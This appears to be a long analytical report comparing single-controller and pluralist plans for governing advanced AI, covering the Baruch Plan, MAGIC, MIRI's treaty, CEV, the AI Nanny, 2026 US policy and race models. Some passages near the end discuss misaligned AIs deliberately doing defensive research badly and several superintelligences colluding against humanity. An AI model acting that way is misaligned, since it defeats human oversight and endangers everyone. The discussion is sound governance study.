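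Other countries could join later, including China. Countries that stayed out would still share in the profits and receive promises about their sovereignty if they didn't train very large models without permission or attack a member. A country that broke these conditions would lose all AI-related trade. India, the world's largest democracy, is not among the founders. The author concedes that the plan underrepresents most of the world's people, but thinks it may be the best that the United States would accept. The leadership would be partly coercive in Snidal's terms, since the author expects countries to join because staying out might leave them powerless. They could still gain from joining without having freely agreed to the arrangement.

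Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country can share a strategic technology and later give up some of its control, but much weaker evidence that the same would happen with AGI. The United States accepted a smaller share partly because everyone expected its lead to shrink. Forethought notes that the country may be less willing to make such a deal if its dominance is growing, which is what an intelligence explosion would cause. Competition from cables and regional satellites also limited Intelsat's power, whereas the AGI coalition would exist to prevent competition. AGI has far more military uses, so members would have more reason to keep secrets from one another. One commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that a multilateral project could hardly stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might rule out such a project.

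Allies have more to bargain with than they had in 1964, when the United States could have built communications satellites without them. Today it needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make the best chips. That strengthens the case that a coalition of allies could get real concessions from the United States, at least until American industry can replace those suppliers.

The draft treaty's author still tentatively favours an international project but has become more hesitant since first writing the plan, because an intelligence explosion now seems more likely to be modest and companies may have enough commercial incentive to solve alignment themselves. If so, well-regulated private development would look better by comparison, which is close to what Hadshar and Davidson concluded in 2024.

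### What the US government did in 2026

So far the United States has chosen a much looser approach than any of these plans. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order intended to promote innovation and reduce burdensome regulation. It calls on the government to work "collaboratively with the private sector" on security (EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). In early August officials reviewed the resulting framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Companies may submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release (Goryachev, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, 2026). The framework sets rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, and protects the companies' intellectual property.

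On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

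On 3 December, officials and company leaders set the first deadlines, which cover four of the Accord's main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

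None of this merges the labs, pools their chips or puts an official in charge of building AGI, as a Manhattan Project would. It also doesn't give any ally a vote, as Forethought's treaty would. Amodei's coalition is somewhat closer to current policy, because the United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, which he credits with much of the American lead. But he wants democracies to coordinate and tighten those controls, and the government to be able to block dangerous models after mandatory tests. The government does have powers it can use against an uncooperative lab, and in June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for a few weeks.

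These policies could change quickly. The United States went from Kennedy's commitment to a signed Intelsat agreement in only three years, and a frightening advance in AI could create similar urgency. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is already considering whether to turn the Accord into binding regulation. Even if it did, several companies would be competing under one government's rules, the arrangement Hadshar and Davidson tentatively preferred to a single project.

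## An international body or an AI system as the controller

Some people want a single controller for advanced AI but don't want it to be a nation or company. Instead, they have proposed a body that every country could join or an AI system built to serve everyone.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under a world authority. Two of its scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had expected the American and British lead in atomic weapons to last no more than three or four years, according to the online history *The Manhattan Project*. They thought only an international agreement could protect anyone from the arms race that would follow.

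In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), a speech to the United Nations, the financier Bernard Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, from uranium supplies to the plants making bomb material. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, but countries could run research reactors and do other safe work under licence. This division would make inspection easier, because a dangerous plant run by anyone else would be illegal whatever its purpose.

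Baruch listed five offences, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a licence. He wanted swift punishment, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months. He therefore insisted that no great power could use its United Nations veto to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working.

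The American diplomat Smith (1946) reported that the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, instead proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. In a later General Assembly debate, recorded by the United Nations, a speaker objected that the Soviet approach had no effective means of enforcement. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. The Soviet Union would have had to accept inspectors under Baruch's plan while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to give up their bombs without a reliable way to check that nobody was building new ones.

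Kihss (1946) reported in the New York Herald Tribune that the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko objected that removing the veto violated the United Nations Charter. The plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and it never took effect. Better terms might not have saved it, because Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

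Abolishing the veto would have removed a legal obstacle to punishing the Soviet Union, but the Soviet army could still have resisted. Baruch did not say whose forces would enforce a punishment if a great power fought back. However much uranium it owned, the Authority would not have been a singleton unless it could win such a fight.

### One laboratory for the world

A "CERN for AI" would be a laboratory that many governments fund and run together, like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Bostrom points out that it would not by itself stop anyone from building AGI elsewhere. It might also be slower than a company, and it would have trouble keeping secrets with an international staff. To become the only AGI project, it would need a binding agreement in which every state capable of building AGI gave up its own project.

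Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, combine the laboratory with that agreement. MAGIC would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its researchers would first try to match the capabilities of existing models using designs they could prove safe, and only then build more capable ones. If they could not prove a design safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Member countries would share the benefits, such as new medical treatments.

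The laboratory would be isolated from the internet, and staff who revealed its secrets could go to prison. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggest that a network of fewer than ten laboratories might work, though it would be harder to secure. Secrecy would also make it hard for outsiders to check MAGIC's safety claims if nearly everyone able to judge the most advanced AI worked there and could not talk about it.

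Hausenloy and colleagues don't say how members would vote, and they leave open whether the ban is politically feasible. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, would let development proceed once "world leaders and AI experts" had found it safe and beneficial. The leaders and experts could easily disagree, particularly if some of their countries stood to gain more than others.

### A treaty against superintelligence

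MIRI's draft treaty would stop everyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The table compares this draft with the two earlier plans.

| | Baruch Plan | MAGIC | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may build the dangerous technology** | The Authority | One world laboratory | Nobody, until it is safe |
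| **Who decides** | The Authority, with no veto over punishment | Member states and experts, under rules still to be agreed | An executive council, at first only the United States and China, each with a veto |
| **What they monitor** | Uranium, thorium, plants and research | Large training runs, through cloud-computing companies, and later AI chips | AI chips, training runs and researchers |
| **What happens to violators** | Penalties fixed in advance by treaty | Loss of access to AI chips and the equipment to make them | Sanctions, then stronger action to disrupt the project |

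The draft sets its limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is less than some companies were already using in 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Outside a monitored facility, nobody may keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025.

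Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because better methods let developers do more with less computing power. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, too little to need approval. Inspectors would therefore interview researchers and watch where they work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers.

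The draft gives council members the veto that Baruch insisted on ruling out. The whole council must agree to an inspection of a suspicious site, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The two countries would rely mainly on their own intelligence services to catch each other cheating, and on whistleblowers, who could claim asylum abroad. The veto should make the treaty easier for both to sign, but if one cheats, the council can't act against it and the other has to respond on its own.

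Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control a superintelligence, and there would be few ways to stop them from making their rule permanent. This reply matters most to readers who think, unlike MIRI, that a lab could align a superintelligence in time.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the will to sign such a treaty, and propose building up to it in stages. Delay makes it harder because, they write, once AI can substantially automate AI development, a treaty must also control how people *run* existing models, which requires more invasive inspections. AI already writes most of the leading labs' code, so negotiators may soon need those controls, if they don't already. The treaty would also leave open who should build superintelligence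 once it is safe. One suggested condition for lifting the halt is a globally monitored development project, which would need its own controller.

### Shareholders instead of a governing body

Bostrom's open global investment model needs no new international body. In it, a government regulates AGI companies that have shareholders all over the world. Foreign governments could also buy shares, with each country limited to perhaps 20%, and the company's home government would punish violations under ordinary law. In a preamble for the website LessWrong, Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and says he doesn't hold it with great conviction.

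Foreign investors would need protection from the home government, which might seize a successful company. Like Forethought's draft treaty, Bostrom's model could spread the data centres over several countries and include kill switches. In his version, each foreign country would hold a cryptographic key, and the data centres would shut down only if, say, two-thirds of those countries stopped sending approval.

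Bostrom argues that this is fairer than a national project. On the Gini scale, 0 means everyone has an equal share and 1 means one person has everything. He estimates that worldwide stock ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and by nobody else would score 0.96, because Americans are only 4.2% of the world's population.

But control could be much more concentrated than ownership. In Bostrom's illustrative numbers, an ordinary share has one vote and a founder's share has 1,000. If 1% of the shares were founders' shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer to distribute votes widely. Even with equal votes, though, foreign shareholders would have a share of the profits and some influence, but the home government could still block a product or halt development.

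### A machine that acts on everyone's wishes

An AI system might serve everyone without belonging to any country or company. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes telling the first superintelligence to work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured further together. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B would go against his request but follow what Yudkowsky calls his volition.

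The machine would act where people's considered wishes agree and leave options open where they don't. It would weigh how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky hoped it would set a few background rules, simple enough for everyone to learn, and not manage individual lives. As people became wiser, their direct votes could take over. If humanity's considered wish was for a different system, or for none, the machine would replace itself or shut down.

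LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems: the machine would be extremely hard to build, and people's values might not converge. Yudkowsky also warns that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish even on reflection, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He refuses to prevent this with a built-in bill of rights because that would impose the programmers' morality on everyone else.

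### The AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposes a more modest machine, an "AI Nanny" that would keep the planet under control while people worked out how to create superintelligence well. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, describes a powerful but limited AGI with mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers. It could delay superintelligence or prevent it forever. An Alignment Forum entry adds that it would be connected to a global surveillance network and control humanity's robots.

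GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI* describes an AI whose instructions would include blocking any technology that could hinder it, reinterpreting its goals when people prompted it to, and handing control to another AI at a fixed time. People would still decide what should come after it, but until the handover they would be constantly observed and could not build a rival.

Goertzel's plan has much the same purpose as the pivotal act MIRI described in 2017, and a similar weakness. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, cited on GreaterWrong, argue that building a safe Nanny would require solving most of the problems of building a fully trustworthy superintelligence. If they are right, the Nanny would give people little extra time for that work, because they would have to do most of it before building the Nanny.

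### Who writes the instructions

Somebody has to decide whose wishes the AI counts and how far it extrapolates them, or when a Nanny AI gives up control. By default, the lab that builds the system would decide. Labs already write instructions of this kind for their models, as Anthropic does in its constitution. Governments could take over this role. Forethought's draft treaty would let its members set limits on the instructions, for example to stop an AI from being loyal to a single country or person. *SIAI CV critique*, a response to Yudkowsky's essay, predicts that the US government would take over a true AI built by a small group, in which case officials would write the instructions.

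Yudkowsky recognises that the programmers' choices could greatly affect humanity's future, since different reasonable definitions of "volition" might produce different results. He would not let them steer the machine once it was running, but they could switch it off before the final decision to let it run. They might also appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and say only yes or no.

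Programmers who can veto a result and try another definition could keep doing so until they get the future they personally prefer. Suppose one reasonable definition in ten would produce that future. If they could reject 15 results and try a 16th, they would have an 81% chance of finding it, compared with 27% under the limit of three tries that Yudkowsky suggests.

Yudkowsky's main defence is that a machine aimed at everyone's considered wishes would have no self-interest. A president or chief executive may cling to power or pass it to their children, but this machine would give its programmers' wishes no more weight than anyone else's. Yudkowsky asks what advice he would give al-Qaeda if its programmers were building the first superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. Neither side would adopt the other's values, but each could advise the other to include everybody,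 and he says he would follow that advice himself.

This is a good answer to the fear of a selfish ruler, as long as the lab gives the machine those instructions and they work. But the lab could instead tell the machine to serve only the lab's own members, and outsiders might never find out. Yudkowsky thought the machine should not argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because they needed to develop their own philosophies. Someone who hated a decision therefore could not tell whether the machine had foreseen something they had missed or its programmers had given their own wishes extra weight.

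## The case against any single controller

Pluralists object to giving any single actor control, so they expect trouble whether that actor is a company, a president, a world council or even a well-built machine. Bostrom supplies some of their best arguments, although he thinks a singleton is likely and could turn out well.

### How outside pressure corrects a failing state

Bostrom lists several things that might limit the damage if a state adopts a ruinous economic system. Other states may overtake it, invade it or intervene. Some of its people may leave. Inventions made elsewhere eventually reach those who stay, and more successful societies give reformers a model to copy. A singleton that goes bad faces none of these pressures, because nobody is outside it. A Cato Institute essay stresses that people harmed by a world government would have nowhere to go.

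These pressures are slow and sometimes fail. Roughly three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and the regime lasted another 28 years. But East Germans could see that a different system worked better. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies inside it for this reason. The singleton would still decide how different they could be. Bostrom later warned that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way.

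In *Perpetual Peace*, written in the 1790s, the philosopher Immanuel Kant contrasted two kinds of peace. A despot secures the first by weakening every other power, and Kant placed this peace on the "graveyard of freedom". The second, which he preferred, rests on a balance among powers that compete vigorously. He also expected laws to lose force as a government's territory grew, so that a universal monarchy would become a despotism and then collapse into anarchy. *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) connects his fear of despotism with a union of states created by coercion, so that fear need not rule out a union that states join freely.

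AI could strengthen Kant's objection, because the despotism he feared might never collapse. An eighteenth-century monarch depended on distant officials and soldiers, but a controller with AI surveillance might govern the whole planet as easily as a city. However, a balance of power did not prevent two world wars, and its next failure could be far more destructive.

Robin Hanson is a leading critic of world government, although Bostrom cites his model of space colonisation in favour of a singleton. In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, Hanson imagines a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when it turns suicidal. To live 83 years, they need about a thousand safe months in a row. A world government would similarly have to avoid a fatal decision for as long as civilisation was to last. In a divided world, when one power destroys itself, others take its place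 and resources.

One commenter replied that governments don't swing at random, and that fixed terms and similar rules protect them from passing moods. Hanson's argument also works only if a power can destroy itself without destroying everyone else. If each power had a 0.1% chance each year of making a fatal decision, a single world government would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. Ten separate powers would make civilisation much safer if each could ruin only itself. But if any of them could end civilisation, the chance of civilisation lasting a thousand years would be about 1 in 22,000.

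Hanson also worries that a world government might slowly decay. *Will World Government Rot?* points out that large software systems become so tangled that their owners eventually replace them. Legal codes, firms and empires also tend to lose flexibility as they age, and industries with very few firms innovate less. Without outside rivals, a world government would be freer to suppress dissent and entrench itself. These are only analogies, and Hanson leaves open whether global governance would behave more like an ageing firm or an open industry.

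*Beware Competent World Govt* treats a world government that is good at pursuing a bad goal as more worrying than a badly run one. If a competent government aimed to preserve itself and please its residents, it might block every rival while humanity dwindled comfortably to extinction. A badly run government would probably not last that long. This concern applies especially to a superintelligent controller, because its advocates expect it to be far more competent than any human bureaucracy.

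### Three separate claims

So far the argument has been that dividing power produces better results. Pluralists make two other claims, and people often run all three together.

One argument against any single controller is that nobody should hold the role, however well they would perform it. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt makes this case in an essay comparing a single successful AGI project to Tolkien's One Ring. He argues that a project powerful enough to take over the world wrongs everyone else even if it treats them well, because they depend on its goodwill, like slaves with a kind master. He takes this idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that being free means nobody has the power to dominate you.

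Consent might answer this objection, but a record of good government would not. Cotton-Barratt thinks a large international coalition would be better than a company or a single country if citizens approved and supervised it, although he doubts there would be time for that if AI advanced very fast. The objection therefore counts heavily against a lab that seizes control and much less against a democratic world republic that people chose to join. Cotton-Barratt says his essay is deliberately one-sided. He allows that a single project may be the best option, but he wants anyone who chooses it to recognise that it does a kind of evil.

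The other claim is that nobody can be trusted to choose the controller. Good candidates may exist, but the role would also attract people who want power, and the world has no reliable way to tell them apart. Whoever chooses must also be trustworthy. After OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, complained that the company had centralised power in an "undemocratic and unaccountable board of five people" (Fortune, 2023). The board was there to check whoever ran the lab, but the public had not chosen its members.

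Elections partly protect a country from bad leaders because voters can replace them a few years later. A controller of advanced AI that nobody can displace could cancel the next election, so the first choice would have to be right. Even a good choice might not be enough, since power could change the person who held it.

These claims need different evidence. Someone can believe that any single controller would be illegitimate and that nobody could choose one safely, but still accept one if the alternative were human extinction. Pluralists therefore also have to show that a world with divided power would probably survive.

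### When attack is easier than defence

Bostrom's hypothetical bomb made from glass, metal and a battery is the hardest case for pluralists. If one person in a million wanted to use it, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide. A defence that stopped 99.9% of them would still let eight through, and if each bomb destroyed a city, eight cities would be lost. If the weapon could kill everyone, the defence would have to stop every attempt. Competition and emigration don't help here, because they correct mistakes over years and only if someone survives to learn from them.

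In a reply to Bostrom, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson doubts that the world is moving in this direction. People often say that guns, germs and hacking let small groups do more and more damage, but he had not seen data showing such a trend. He also warns against designing governments around extreme and unlikely scenarios, since people can imagine equally extreme ones in which the government is the danger. These cautions are reasonable, but Hanson was writing in 2018, before AI could do much to help an amateur attack computer systems. Past trends are also weak evidence about a weapon that nobody has invented yet.

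Buterin (2025) concedes in *d/acc* that free and decentralised societies do best where defence is easy. Where defence is hard, he expects a war of all against all and eventually rule by the strongest. Someone might also offer to protect everyone and then stay in charge permanently.

Buterin proposes "d/acc", short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that are better for protecting people than for harming them, without giving central authorities more power. He distrusts such authorities partly because they can cause the disasters they are supposed to prevent. He notes that research funded by several governments may have started the Covid pandemic, although scientists still dispute this.

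### Better defences

Buterin imagines a dangerous new virus in 2042. A day after scientists identify its sequence, pocket devices can test the air for it. Instructions for making a vaccine in any modern medical facility should follow within weeks. At first most people rely on filtered air. About 60% then wear a mask when a device detects the virus and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak dies out in two months.

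A defence against disease doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If cleaner air halves that number and masks and staying at home cut the rest by 40%, each infects only 0.9 others, and the outbreak shrinks even if nobody catches the person who released the virus. But people can't block a nuclear explosion this way, and Bostrom points out that destruction may keep its advantage over defence in some fields no matter how far technology advances.

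Defences also have to arrive in time. In an online discussion of Buterin's ideas in July 2025, Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before that problem appeared. One reason is that a defence often benefits many people who don't pay for it. Buterin suggests public funding for such work. He also suggests holding equipment owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give every laboratory and data centre a reason to improve its security. There is also some private support. The start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme for companies developing defensive technology, according to 80,000 Hours.

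Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, doubts that defences alone are enough. He accepts that it is better to "armor the sheep" than to hunt the wolves, but notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't give everyone body armour. He thinks it might be safe for weaker AIs to be misaligned, but that the most powerful ones must be aligned.

Several participants discussed what would happen if those AIs were misaligned. One pointed out that people would be relying on the same AIs to invent their defences, and the AIs could deliberately do this badly. Tom Davidson suggested comparing an AI's best ideas with those of human experts to check whether it had left out something important. Kokotajlo replied that people would probably disagree about whether an omission was suspicious. Lukas Finnveden added that several misaligned superintelligences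 might cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Having many AIs therefore protects people only if at least some are aligned and strong enough to matter.

### Limiting access without a ruler

Pluralists can also try to keep a dangerous technology out of most people's hands. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a DNA synthesis machine. If one person in a million is a would-be destroyer, as assumed earlier, a random group of 100,000 people has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. For a group of 1,000, the chance is 0.1%, and background checks could reduce it further. The companies could be in different countries, under different governments, provided they all followed strict enough rules.

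Limiting access to a technology fails if its ingredients are already widely available, like glass and batteries. It may also stop working as the technology becomes cheaper. Buterin expects that anything AI can do on a supercomputer will probably be possible on a laptop five years later. Limiting access can delay a technology's spread, but the world has to use that time to build defences.

Buterin proposes an emergency pause on AI that no single government would control. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that let it run only if three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, all signed an approval each week. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies could not shut down one country's data centres and spare another's. The pause is meant to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Buterin prefers this to Aschenbrenner's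 plan for an American lead because everyone would face the same limits.

Buterin's design, which he calls a temporary stopgap, would make it easy to stop AI and hard for anyone to keep it for themselves. One refusal would stop the machines, whereas a veto in the United Nations Security Council blocks action. That refusal could be mistaken or malicious. If each of the three bodies had an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing, there would be a 14% chance that at least one did. A country could also make hardware without the special chip. Buterin suggests random inspections, but somebody would still have to act against a powerful country that failed one.

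Having several developers also doesn't require giving everyone access to the most dangerous AI. A government could license five labs, inspect them and prevent them from publishing models that would help people make weapons. This answers much of the objection about easy attacks, which is mainly about widespread access. But it only works if the labs can protect their models from theft and someone can shut down an unlicensed competitor. Cotton-Barratt warns that a handful of projects might collude and so become a single controller in practice.

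These replies are fairly convincing for AI that needs large data centres, since the number of places to inspect is limited. They are much weaker for a weapon that anyone can make at home. If such a weapon appeared and no defence worked, pluralists would have to accept some form of intensive policing. They could still insist on dividing control of the policing, as Bostrom suggests, but they could not promise the privacy and freedom that attract many people to pluralism.

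### What pluralists need to offer instead

Pluralists need agreements that participants can verify, so that nobody gains by cheating in secret. They also need shared standards for deciding when an AI is too dangerous to train or release. Without these standards, developers may move to the country with the weakest rules.

Kokotajlo himself opposes a single AI hegemon and wants international coordination of AGI development, which he compares to the UN Security Council. Noah Weinberger, a political science student, replied that any of the Council's five permanent members can veto action against itself or its allies. An agreement needs some way to bind its strongest members when they most want to break it, a problem that Baruch's plan also ran into in 1946.

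The number of developers also matters. The table compares the unilateralist's curse, measured here as the chance that at least one developer takes a reckless step, with the chance that all of them join in an abuse of power. It assumes that developers act independently, that each has a 30% chance of joining an abuse, and that any developer that refuses can stop it.

| Developers | At least one is reckless, at 5% each | At least one is reckless, at 1% each | All join an abuse, at 30% each |
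|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 30% |
| 3 | 14% | 3% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | Less than 0.001% |

The first few extra developers provide most of the protection against abuse, while every additional one adds to the danger of recklessness. If abuse and recklessness are equally bad, the best number of developers is three when each has a 5% chance of being reckless, and four if standards and inspections reduce that chance to 1%. These figures are invented, and real labs are not independent, but the example shows why pluralists can't assume that more developers are always better.

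The assumption that one honest developer can stop an abuse is especially important. A developer that is far behind its rivals may be unable to stop one, so having more developers gives little protection unless they stay reasonably close in power.

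## Whether one project could get far enough ahead, and what trying does to the race

Control by a single actor requires one project to get so far ahead that nobody can restrain it, whereas pluralism depends on developers staying close in power. Trying to gain that lead also changes how everyone else behaves, and a failed attempt could speed up the race without producing a single controller.

### From AGI to world government

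Forethought gives the clearest account of how the first AGI project could end up governing the world. Even if its developers know how to align an AGI, they still have to write its instructions and decide who may change them or settle unclear cases. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board, which would then by default control this AGI and every later system the project built.

If the AGI set off a large enough intelligence explosion, the project would soon have superintelligence while everyone else still had much weaker AI. Unless other actors stepped in quickly, this would give the project a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought suggests that it might automate over 99% of the economy, build its own army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. The project could still give power back, for example by publishing its models,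 but nobody could force it to.

Forethought regards this as one possibility among several. Progress might instead hit bottlenecks that let competitors catch up. The outcome depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts and how much of it the project can manage without outside help. For instance, a project that needs new chips every few months depends on its chip suppliers.

Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely kind of project to get far enough ahead. The company's government starts with far more physical force, can watch what the company does, and can take it over once the company's power becomes obvious. A national project has no such authority above it, but other countries could pressure it to share its model weights by threatening war or withholding parts that chip factories need. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to stop.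 The weak position of private companies is a problem for people who want a safety-minded lab in control, because the lab would have to escape its government's notice or win its support.

### How far ahead the leaders were in late 2026

In late 2026, no lab had a long public lead. On 28 October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index of AI models. Three weeks later, another new Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked third behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were Chinese and some months behind.

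Such rankings cover only the models that labs let outsiders test. The leading labs also have stronger unreleased models, so the true gaps could be larger or smaller, and even the labs may not know which.

Even a lead of a few months could matter in a fast enough intelligence explosion. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan uses a scenario in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field within 18 months. Progress accelerates so much that the second half takes only about three months. A lab three months behind would therefore be about halfway when the leader finished, but it would still finish about three months later unless the leader found a way to stop it. Sabotaging the rival's computers might take much less time than building an army, which requires factories.

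The evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research is mixed. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The rise is steep, but the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. Even if Claude did its 26% instantly and people did everything else at their usual pace, the company would move only 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, it would move ten times as fast. A lab could therefore automate much of its research without speeding up dramatically, then accelerate suddenly.

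Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. DeepMind attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

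Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. According to The News International (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The index is better evidence than his remark because it is a measurement, but the remark may reflect newer models. These reports are consistent with a close race that one lab could still win by a wide margin, and they give little reason to be confident about which lab that would be.

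### What a government can do to a lab

The US government has already shown that it can overrule a leading lab. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a de facto licensing system, although the executive order behind it disclaims any licensing requirement.

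Anthropic also fought the Pentagon over military use of Claude. The company wanted assurances that nobody would use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

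These events support Forethought's view of companies, but they don't prove that a government would act in time. Withdrawing a model from customers does not by itself stop a lab from using it for research, and an intelligence explosion would happen inside the lab. Officials would have to notice it and agree on what to do, perhaps within a few months. Courts can also block government action. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation of Anthropic, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

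The Pentagon dispute was partly about who makes the final decision on what a model will do, and Forethought's argument starts from the same question. A government strong enough to stop a lab from controlling advanced AI might take control itself.

### Why competitors cut safety

In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model how the number of competitors and the hostility between them affect safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

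A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is enmity. Teams don't care who wins when enmity is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when it is 1. When *µ* is small, taking risks matters more than skill.

Suppose there are two teams, with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one team lowers its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about a point, and each win is worth *s*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now a point more likely to end in disaster, so it loses half a point. Cutting safety therefore benefits a team whenever *s* is above 0.5. Both teams end up at 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each would have won only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose from taking risks.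 Safety falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

In general, teams without this information choose *s* = *µ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or complete safety if that figure is above 1. The table shows the chance of disaster when *µ* = 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
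|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and having fewer teams usually does too. But more teams lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *µ* = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

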